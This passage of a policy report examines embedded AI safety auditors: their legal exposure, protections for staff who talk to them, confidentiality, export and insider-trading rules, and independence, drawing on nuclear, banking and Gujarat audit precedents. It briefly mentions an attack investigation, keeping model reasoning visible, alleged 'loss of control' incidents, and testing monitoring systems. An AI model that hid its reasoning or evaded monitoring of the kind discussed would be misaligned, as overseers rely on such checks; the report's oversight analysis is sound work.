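HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay hackers to report flaws, tried to fill this gap in 2026 with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. Promising support is weaker than promising to pay a researcher's legal costs, and the framework binds only the companies that adopt it. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't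 respond to CyberScoop's questions about it.

Anthropic's terms for outside researchers let them do only what is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists, and ask them to coordinate with the company before publishing. Those terms are sensible for researchers the company doesn't know, but they would severely restrict an embedded auditor, whose job may be to find out how far an attack can go. The auditor's contract should therefore say that it overrides the host's ordinary terms of use, including when the auditor tests a public model from home.

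### Claims by people harmed after a favourable report

If an auditor judged a company's safeguards adequate and someone got past them three months later and killed people, the victims' families would sue the company and might well sue the auditor too.

Courts have been fairly protective of accountants in similar positions when the loss was purely financial. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), New York's highest court ruled that a lender who had relied on a company's audited accounts could not hold the accountants liable for carelessness. Judge Benjamin Cardozo worried about liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". California's Supreme Court ruled similarly in Bily v. Arthur Young (1992), but allowed claims by people the auditor meant to influence.

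Judges are less protective of auditors when someone has been physically hurt. In Hanberry v. Hearst (1969), a woman said she had slipped in new shoes advertised with *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, although the publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes. An AI auditor whose conclusion appears in a company's marketing could face a similar argument.

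A narrow audit scope may not fully protect the auditor from liability. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. TÜV said its job was to check the system, not to test the implants, but a Paris appeal court held it negligent in 2021.

Someone suing an AI auditor would still have to show that a careful audit would have found the problem and that the company would have acted on it, which would often be difficult. It would also be hard to define a careful audit because there are no settled standards, and this uncertainty could hurt either the plaintiff or the auditor.

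Auditors can reduce their legal risk by stating exactly which version of a system they tested, on what dates, and what they could not examine. They can also buy professional insurance. They could ask the host to cover claims from outsiders, but the SEC treats that as incompatible with independence for financial auditors, because it gives them less reason to be careful. Complete immunity by statute would also weaken that incentive. If insurers are unwilling to cover this work, a cap on damages for honest mistakes, with full liability for recklessness, seems a better compromise.

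A host could sue an auditor for defamation over an unfavourable report. Truth is a defence, and California lets people sued over statements on public issues ask a judge to dismiss a weak case early and award them legal fees. Losing access is a greater threat to METR than such a suit.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An auditor inside a company depends on employees who know where to look. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped run the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

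The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the firings. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders on the Hugging Face investigation, as the suspected leaker. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three researchers.

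OpenAI says that the three safety researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. In a statement on 9 October, carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the three had described in public. It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once, and that these violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

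The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had given the reason only verbally and without details. He also wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised discussions with Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that the version Greenblatt received contained no company secrets.

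OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang had asked the company to remove the access, later opened a sensitive message by accident, and reported it within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing secrets or the private affairs of former staff. But it hasn't said publicly what information it believes the three mishandled, and they say it never told them in writing either. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, considers explanations ranging from a pretext to misconduct so serious that the company had to fire them.

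On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise that OpenAI would not fire people who share safety information.

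OpenAI announced its embedded assessors three days after that deadline. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. All three former employees argued that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things, according to thezvi.

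### Protecting employees who talk to auditors

Even if OpenAI had good reasons, the dismissals may have made its staff less useful to auditors. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote on X that some worried about the company searching their phones for messages to third parties. These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with the company, but such fear would be understandable after the dismissals.

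Auditors can miss an early warning if an employee is too frightened to talk to them. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. An auditor who had heard the same claim could have checked whether it was true.

Existing law mostly does not protect employees for what they tell auditors. SB 53 would protect an OpenAI safety researcher who told a manager or the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If the researcher then showed that the report had contributed to a dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. This protection is strong, but auditors are not on SB 53's list of people who may receive the report, or on the New York,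 Illinois and federal lists.

The trade-secret immunity has the same gap, although it covers disclosures to a lawyer. An audit team could therefore give employees the number of an independent lawyer, who could advise them on whether and how to report a suspected violation to officials. A better solution would be for legislators to protect disclosures to any auditor the company has admitted. The company already trusts that auditor with secrets, so the change would add little risk for it.

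Companies don't have to wait for this. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such a policy could list the approved channels and forbidden subjects, and rule out dismissal for honest mistakes within those limits. Anthropic's instructions to its staff about METR already do part of this. A written policy would also help a company after a real leak, because the company could show which limit the employee had broken.

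Auditors have to be careful about what they promise the employees they interview. Unlike journalists in California, they have no general legal privilege to protect their sources, so a court could order them to hand over their notes. Such an order is plausible, since California sued OpenAI in November over what it calls 80 incidents of "loss of control", as ITPro reported. Auditors can keep names out of interview notes, but should tell employees beforehand that a court might still ask who said what.

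### Secrecy and separation between clients

An auditor's main duty to the host is to keep its secrets, and for a private auditor this duty comes mostly from the contract. An auditor who breaks it can face an injunction and damages. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, but prosecutors have to prove that the accused intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically. Carelessness doesn't meet that requirement, and leaking to a journalist for reasons of conscience might not meet it either.

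Government officials face a stricter rule. Under 18 U.S.C. 1905, a federal official or employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and must lose their job. Under 18 U.S.C. 1906, a bank examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans without permission also faces up to a year in prison. Section 1906 covers examiners "public or private", so Congress has already made private examiners liable to prison for disclosing secrets, but only these two kinds.

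Extending such a penalty to AI auditors might persuade companies to give them more access and escort them less. But it could make auditors nervous about publishing anything a prosecutor might call secret. If legislators want a criminal penalty, they should limit it to deliberate disclosure of a few defined things, such as model weights and unreleased designs. They should also exempt reports to officials and anything the contract allows the auditor to publish.

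The threat of prison would do little to prevent accidental disclosure, which is the more ordinary risk. METR published its safeguards against this in February 2026, eight months before its team moved into Anthropic. Staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made the model. The people evaluating a model work on a private copy of METR's code, so colleagues on other projects can't learn about the model from changes to the shared version.

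METR warns staff about how easily they can reveal confidential information by accident. A meeting title on a booking screen can reveal a project. Saying "we don't have access to that model" can also reveal one, because if staff decline to answer the next time someone asks, that person will infer that they do have access. New staff practise with mock questioning, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

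METR also limits what staff may say about the labs. They can point out that a company's published safety policy lacks a particular component, but they shouldn't say that no lab is close to some capability, because listeners would assume the claim was based on inside knowledge. One drawback of working with several clients is that auditors have to be more guarded in public than commentators without such knowledge.

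METR's computer controls are fairly conventional. Staff log in with strong authentication, can run only approved software on work computers, and can reach most services only from approved devices. Outside experts advise METR on security, and METR tests its systems at least once a year. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certificate, for which an accountant assessed the design of its controls at one point in time. A Type II report would give a host more evidence, because it tests whether controls worked over several months.

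Besides the theft of a key to public models, METR disclosed in August that attackers had systematically probed its internet-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR set a good precedent by publishing both incidents, and hosts could require auditors by contract to report breaches promptly.

### Security vetting and export rules

METR runs background and reference checks when it hires. NTIA recommended in 2024 that companies vet outside researchers before showing them sensitive parts of an AI system, but there is no common standard for what the vetting should cover. A host will usually want to know about criminal convictions, undisclosed ties to rivals and links to foreign governments. It would be better for the auditor's employer to hold the vetting file and certify the result, because a host that knows about an auditor's debts or divorce could use that information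 against them.

Only the government can grant auditors a security clearance, and it normally needs a reason, such as work on a classified contract. If a lab does classified work, its auditors may have to leave that part of the business out of the audit and say so in their report.

Export law adds another restriction. If someone in the United States shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the Commerce Department treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A British auditor on a work visa counts as foreign under this rule, but a Chinese citizen with a green card doesn't. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

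Whether a lab needs an export licence depends on what it shows and to whom. An auditor who walks past a rack of chips usually sees no controlled technology, but one who reads an unpublished design file might. In January 2025 the Commerce Department announced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but four months later it said it would not enforce them. The host should classify its material before the auditors arrive and tell them which files are restricted. Auditors have to avoid sending those files to a colleague abroad or taking them out of the country on a laptop, because both count as exports.

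Hosts that accept only American citizens to avoid the problem would shrink an already small pool of auditors and could break the law. Immigration law restricts hiring by citizenship, and General Motors paid a settlement in 2023 after the Justice Department accused it of using export rules to justify discrimination. It would usually be better to obtain a licence for one person, or to let only some members of a team see the controlled files.

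### Trading on what an auditor learns

An embedded auditor may learn that a model has failed a safety test weeks before investors do. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic may soon sell shares to the public, but an auditor's duty not to trade applies even before a listing, because American insider-trading law also covers shares in private companies.

In United States v. O'Hagan (1997), a lawyer bought shares in a company after learning that a client of his firm planned to take it over. The Supreme Court held that someone who trades on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source commits fraud, even if they don't work for the company whose shares they buy. Under SEC rules, agreeing to keep information confidential can create this duty, so an auditor probably takes it on by signing the host's secrecy agreement. Passing the information to a friend who trades can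 also be illegal.

Insider trading law can extend to other companies' shares. In 2024 a California jury found Matthew Panuwat, an employee of a drug company, liable for insider trading because he bought options in a similar business after learning that a larger firm was about to buy his employer. By the same reasoning, an auditor who discovers that a lab's next model needs far fewer chips should not sell Nvidia shares.

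Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. An auditor's restricted list should also include the host's main investors, suppliers and listed rivals, though auditors can still own broad index funds. METR warns its staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects on which they may have inside knowledge. This is wise because American commodities law has its own ban on fraud, which can apply to those markets.

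METR sent the companies in its Frontier Risk Report pilot a draft of the public version a week before release. Anyone who receives such a draft may learn something about a rival that investors don't yet know, so the auditor should include a covering letter telling recipients not to trade on the information or pass it on. The auditor should then release the report to everyone at once, without giving donors an early copy.

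### Present law and its gaps

| Protection or duty | Present legal source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from removal | The contract | No general duty on the host to announce or explain a removal |
| Protection from retaliation | State whistleblower laws for employees and a few contractors; federal law for some reports of fraud | Staff of an auditing organisation are mostly unprotected against the host, and the organisation itself has almost nothing |
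| Protection from trade-secret suits | 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Covers confidential reports of suspected illegality, but not public warnings, lawful dangers or contract claims |
| Protection from computer-misuse claims | Written permission; the 2022 Justice Department policy; voluntary safe harbours | Other companies' systems; civil suits by companies that have promised nothing |
| Protection from claims by people harmed | Court decisions on accountants and certifiers; insurance | No settled standard of care for an AI audit |
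| Protection for employees who talk to auditors | Laws on reports to managers and officials; company policy | Auditors are not protected recipients |
| Confidentiality | The contract and trade-secret law | No equivalent for AI auditors of the criminal penalties on officials and bank examiners |
| Separation between clients | The contract and the auditor's own policy | No common standard |
| Security vetting | The auditor's hiring checks and the host's conditions | No common standard; only the government can grant clearances |
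| Export rules | Commerce Department regulations | Auditors depend on the host to classify its material correctly |
| No insider trading | Securities and commodities law | No specific requirement for AI auditors to keep a restricted list or report their trades |

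## Keeping resident auditors independent

Auditors who own no shares in a company can still come to adopt its point of view. Researchers call this capture, and it seldom involves bribery. After a year in an AI company's office, an auditor knows which engineer really understands the monitoring system and which test results nobody trusts. By then the auditor also eats lunch with the company's engineers, relies on them for explanations, and may want a job there.

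Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two people who worry that resident auditors will lose their independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the staff drinks on Fridays, and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Keeping auditors away from staff would protect their independence but make their audits much less effective. Chiodo says that auditors need access to people above all, because an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

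Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors have been dealing with this trade-off for decades.

### Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1974 as a trial, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. They are government employees, so a plant cannot choose or remove them. The NRC generally assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. Inspectors from its four regional offices visit to carry out the other inspections.

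Residents typically live near the plant, so they may well meet its employees outside work. The NRC (2022) discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and they must tell their managers about any earlier relationship with the plant's staff or contractors. They can stay at one plant for no more than seven years.

The limit used to be five years. NRC staff (1997) wrote that this rule appeared to have helped keep resident inspectors objective, but they were already planning a trial of seven years to balance objectivity with experience. Neither number seems to be based on a measurement of when inspectors start to lose their objectivity, so anyone setting a limit for AI auditors should treat seven years as one agency's compromise.

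Auditors' experience also has to suit the site they are assigned to. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders* cites a survey in which 19% of respondents felt that the NRC did not properly consider technical background when it assigned resident inspectors. A former NRC instructor recalls that the agency sent a new recruit with 30 years' experience of one type of reactor on a course about the other type. A graduate who did well on the same course went to a plant with the type of reactor it hadn't covered.

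### What the residents missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick contained the reactor's high-pressure water there. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

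An NRC task force concluded that the agency had failed to put together information it already had, including that rust-coloured particles were clogging the filters of radiation monitors and boric acid kept building up on the air coolers. For about a year from late 1998, the site had one resident inspector instead of two. The NRC's inspector general later found that inspectors had access to an April 2000 plant report describing red-brown deposits on the reactor, but didn't recognise how serious they were. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in 2004 that the NRC had inspected less and asked fewer questions because it considered the operator a good performer.

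The resident inspectors lacked training in this kind of corrosion, and for a time they were one inspector short. The operator had also given the NRC false information about the condition of the lid. None of this looks much like capture of the inspectors.

The clearest sign of undue sympathy came from NRC headquarters. In late 2001 its staff wanted Davis-Besse to shut down by 31 December so that workers could check for cracks, but they let it run until February. The inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the operator expense, a finding the NRC's chairman disputed. Because those staff weren't based at the plant, the case suggests that rules on tenure and social contact for an auditor's field staff would address only part of the problem. Their managers negotiate with the host, and a director who wants the auditor to keep its access has a reason to tone down a report.

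The NRC is now under pressure to inspect more cheaply. A May 2025 executive order directed it to revise its reactor oversight to reduce "unnecessary burdens". A newer NRC coverage policy, which seems to apply to nuclear fuel facilities and not power reactors, lets regional managers leave gaps in resident coverage, apparently of up to ten working days in a row. In some cases a technical reviewer can fill in after reading up on the site. The policy should save up to 8–10 hours of travel per round trip, along with the associated fees.

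These savings are small, and an AI company might reasonably ask for similar ones. But a host that knows in advance when the auditor will be away could use that time to do things it doesn't want the auditor to see. Under the 2025 edition of the NRC inspection manual, work counts as on-site inspection only if the inspector does it in person, and a contract for auditing an AI company could use the same definition.

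### Resident examiners at American banks

When Anthropic announced METR's access, it compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News. Banks' experience with these inspectors is less reassuring than the comparison suggests.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the biggest banks, asked Columbia University finance professor David Beim to examine how it had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim found that supervisors deferred to the banks, were afraid to speak up, and weakened strong opinions by seeking consensus. One person told Beim they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

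Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as part of an effort to hire more specialists. She examined legal and compliance matters at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and soon began secretly recording meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published extracts from about 46 hours of her recordings in September 2014.

In one extract, the Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman describes a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The supervisors discuss pressing Goldman about it, but raise it gently when they meet Goldman. Segarra had also concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. The senior supervisor urged her to soften that conclusion. She refused, and the Fed fired her in May 2012, after seven months in the job.

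The New York Fed said it "categorically rejects" the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and had dismissed Segarra for poor performance. Goldman said it did have a conflicts policy. At a Senate hearing in November 2014, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, defended its examiners, and the Federal Reserve ordered reviews of whether dissenting views reached senior officials. A federal judge had already dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because the whistleblower law it relied on didn't cover breaches of mere guidance. The judge didn't decide who was right about Goldman.

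The recordings cover one team at one bank, and journalists chose the extracts. It is also normal for a supervisor to overrule a new examiner. The recordings are still persuasive because Beim had described the same habits years earlier, from interviews with other people. An AI audit team could guard against these habits by letting any member add a dissent to the report that the team leader could answer but not delete.

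Having many examiners on site doesn't guarantee effective oversight either. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had about 65 examiners at the bank, but The New York Times reported that none was assigned to the unit that made the trades.

Better statistical evidence comes from smaller banks, which state and federal examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The banks didn't choose who came in a given year, so the difference must come mostly from the examiners. Although these examiners were visitors rather than residents, the result suggests a cheap test for capture, which is to have a second team judge the same company on the same scale and see whether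 it is consistently harsher.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory used to choose its own auditor and pay the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* reports a two-year test of an alternative, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator.

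They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other group, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so an unhappy plant couldn't withhold it.
3. Independent technical staff went back to some plants soon after the audit and repeated the auditors' measurements.
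4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were making up numbers that would pass.

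Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. The old system had evidently made it profitable for auditors to lie even when they could do the job properly.

Pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. This drop is modest relative to the normal spread between plants, and it came mainly from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

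The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A central pool without repeat measurements might only have made auditors lazy, since they would get the fee whatever they wrote down.

The repeat measurements are also the hardest part to copy in AI. Two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, whereas two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer. But a second team can repeat some audit work, such as counting chips, running an attack on a monitoring system, or drawing a fresh sample of transcripts to see whether it supports the first team's description. Repeating even a tenth of the work would give auditors a reason to do all of it carefully, as long as they don't know in advance which parts will be repeated.

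### METR's own money and Accenture's fee

AI companies currently choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories used to. CNA reported that experts regard this as a threat to independence at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Who pays varies more; Anthropic, for example, has very different arrangements with METR and with Accenture, which owns Faculty.

| | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the work at Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | Anthropic |
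| Other business with Anthropic | None disclosed, though METR doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses | A joint business group that sells Claude-based services |
| Other reasons to stay friendly | Access to unreleased models; personal ties to AI company staff | Growing income from work with AI companies |

METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. That removes the most obvious pressure, but METR admits in KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that access to non-public models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. David Sacks,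 a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Sacks has a point about the ties, though they are hard to avoid. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills it needs against possible bias. A simple addition would be to keep auditors off the parts of an audit that concern the work of a partner or close friend at the host.

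Accenture's conflict is larger and would be easier to avoid. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that the two companies formed a group of 30,000 people to be trained on Claude, and that Accenture sells a security product that runs on it. Accenture also expected its work with partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir to more than double within a year. A damning report on Claude would therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

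Financial auditors face much stricter rules. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. SEC rules also forbid most direct business relationships between the two, though an auditor may be an ordinary customer of the company it audits. Accenture's use of Claude Code might fall under that exception, but the joint business group wouldn't.

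The evaluators' open letter, quoted in The Straits Times, sets three conditions for independence: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings. Accenture clearly fails the second condition. METR seems to meet all three as written, but renewed access is a reward too, and a company can make it depend on the findings without saying so.

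Accenture does have advantages. It can hire quickly, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) points to its knowledge of how businesses use AI. Accenture also has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic, though this is less reassuring when it sells so much of Claude. If the arrangement continues, Faculty's pay and promotions should at least not depend on Accenture's sales of Claude, and Faculty should state the relationship at the top of every report.

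The White House accord requires none of this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it calls for independent assessments but does not define independence or specify how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and an independent party to review the quality of their work. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, but readers can confirm the omission in the accord itself.

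### Pooled and government funding

Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It had already proposed such funding in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their highest level of assurance would cost several million dollars a year. Not all of the investment will go to audits of Anthropic, but a fraction of it could probably support a common fund for the whole industry.

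In a 2025 Tech Policy Press article, Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that frontier AI companies would pay into together. They note that philanthropy has filled the funding gap so far but is unpredictable and too small. They also cite Enron as a warning about auditors who depend financially on their clients.

Industry money needn't compromise an auditor if the industry can't control where it goes. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, but a plant that dislikes its resident inspectors still has to pay and can't pick new ones. A pooled fund for AI audits would also need to keep companies from choosing their auditors. If company representatives sat on the board that hires the auditors, the companies would have as much influence as if they hired the auditors directly.

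Government funding would mean auditors didn't depend on companies with products to sell, but it would expose them to politics and budget cuts, as the NRC has found. A fee set in law and paid into a separate account would be safer than a yearly grant. Until legislators act, the companies that signed the accord could set up a voluntary fund. They should commit the money several years in advance, because a company that can stop paying next quarter can still pressure the auditors.

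### Whether competing auditors would sell leniency

The FRONTIER Act bill would instead have developers choose among private auditors with a federal licence. The case for it, published in Fortune (2026), is that licensing would create a market for independent verification, which would draw engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers into a field whose experts now mostly work for the AI companies.

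In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects such a market to reward speed and low cost. The main example is the credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled risky loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If an agency's analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to another agency. The government recognised these agencies too, but any penalty for a bad rating was years away, while refusing the business would have lost them customers immediately.

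The same thing can happen to public regulators. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency, was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, and lenders could switch to it from other regulators. The mortgage lender Countrywide did so in 2007. Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008, had supplied more than a tenth of the agency's income. Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the agency.

People who favour licensing reply that the government would set the safety outcomes and take away the licence of any auditor whose clients failed to meet them. Freedman argues that this would keep the technical facts apart from political decisions. In a related proposal, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic would let private regulators impose penalties on their clients. An auditor that could lose a valuable licence would have reason to be strict, and several competing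 auditors might find better methods than one government office.

That reply works only if the government finds out about lenient audits soon enough. For catastrophic risks, it can't wait for outcomes, because the first bad outcome may be the catastrophe. The licensing body would have to repeat a sample of each auditor's work every year and suspend auditors whose findings it couldn't reproduce. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that auditors report to the government and the company at the same time would help, but somebody in government has to be able to tell a thorough report from a lenient one.

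Scholl also considers assigning auditors at random, but objects that this would remove the competition meant to improve their methods. The Gujarat experiment suggests a way around this. Auditors there couldn't compete for clients, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. A licensing body could similarly give more assignments to auditors whose findings best matched those of repeat audits, without giving the developer a say.

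The small number of AI auditors is a more practical obstacle. If only three organisations can do a particular job and one has a conflict, a random draw chooses between just two. It would still stop the developer from picking the auditor it prefers. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also act as evaluators, so the list of candidates could be longer than it now looks.

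### How many auditors, and for how long

A rushed auditor depends on the host even if nobody pays them. According to KPBS, the nonprofit SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. In four days, an evaluator mostly has to accept the host's account of how the system works. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, says the companies "have all the bargaining power".

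Chiodo argues that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a job they don't understand. METR's six people at Anthropic can't do that. The NRC's approach is more realistic. It combines a small resident team that knows the site with visiting specialists who know the subject. The specialists might have recognised the deposits at Davis-Besse, and they have fewer personal ties to the staff. Jacob Krell, who criticised the METR team's size, told Global Security Mag that the real test is whether Anthropic adds embedded staff as its models become more capable.

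Resident auditors should probably stay at one site for much less than the NRC's seven years. A reactor changes slowly, but an AI company can replace its models and much of its code within a year, so an auditor's knowledge of the site loses value sooner. Two years seems a sensible starting point. The host shouldn't be able to shorten an auditor's stay, and the auditor's employer should appoint the replacement.

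Replacing everyone at once would lose what the team had learned. With six people, the employer could swap two every eight months. Each person would stay two years, and just after a swap, two of the remaining four would have eight months' experience and two would have sixteen. The newcomers would also be well placed to notice oddities the others had got used to.

Auditors should also have to wait before taking a job with the host. Federal law bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave the government, from working for a bank they recently examined. A similar rule would be harder on AI auditors, because the field has few employers and the companies pay far more than nonprofits do. The auditor's employer, or a common fund, could pay part of a departing auditor's salary during the wait.

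## Testing whether presence deters violations

Even an independent and competent auditor may not change what a company does. If a violation earns the company more than it expects to lose, it can treat any penalty as a business expense. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed a simple model of this choice, which quickly shows that some arrangements cannot deter violations.

### When a violation pays

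In Becker's model, the threat of punishment deters a violation when:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that someone detects the violation and punishes it, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is the company's gain.

Suppose a developer could earn an extra $100 million by skipping the tests in its safety policy and releasing a model a month early. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Even if the developer were certain to be caught and fined, it would come out $99 million ahead, so the fine can't deter this violation. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined 3% of it, or €600 million. A €100 million gain stops being worthwhile once *p*, the probability of being caught and fined, exceeds 100 ÷ 600, or one in six.

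The required probability that a violation leads to a fine, *p*, is harder to reach than it sounds, because an auditor has to detect the violation and a regulator then has to fine the company. If auditors detect half of all violations, the regulator must impose a fine in more than a third of those cases. Regulators also don't always impose the maximum, and if the company expected a fine of €200 million, *p* would have to exceed one half.

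Daily fines help only against long violations. At $1 million a day, the rate in the FRONTIER Act bill, even a fine that was certain to be imposed would take 100 days to cancel a $100 million gain, and the developer in the example needed only a month.

A developer can also lose customers, government contracts and staff. Suppose publishing the violation would cost the developer $500 million in business. With the $1 million fine, it would stand to lose $501 million, and a detection rate of 20% would be enough to deter it. Nearly all of the deterrence would come from publication, so an auditor who can't publish would have little effect. But nobody knows how customers would react. If the lost business came to only $250 million, the detection rate would have to be about 40%.

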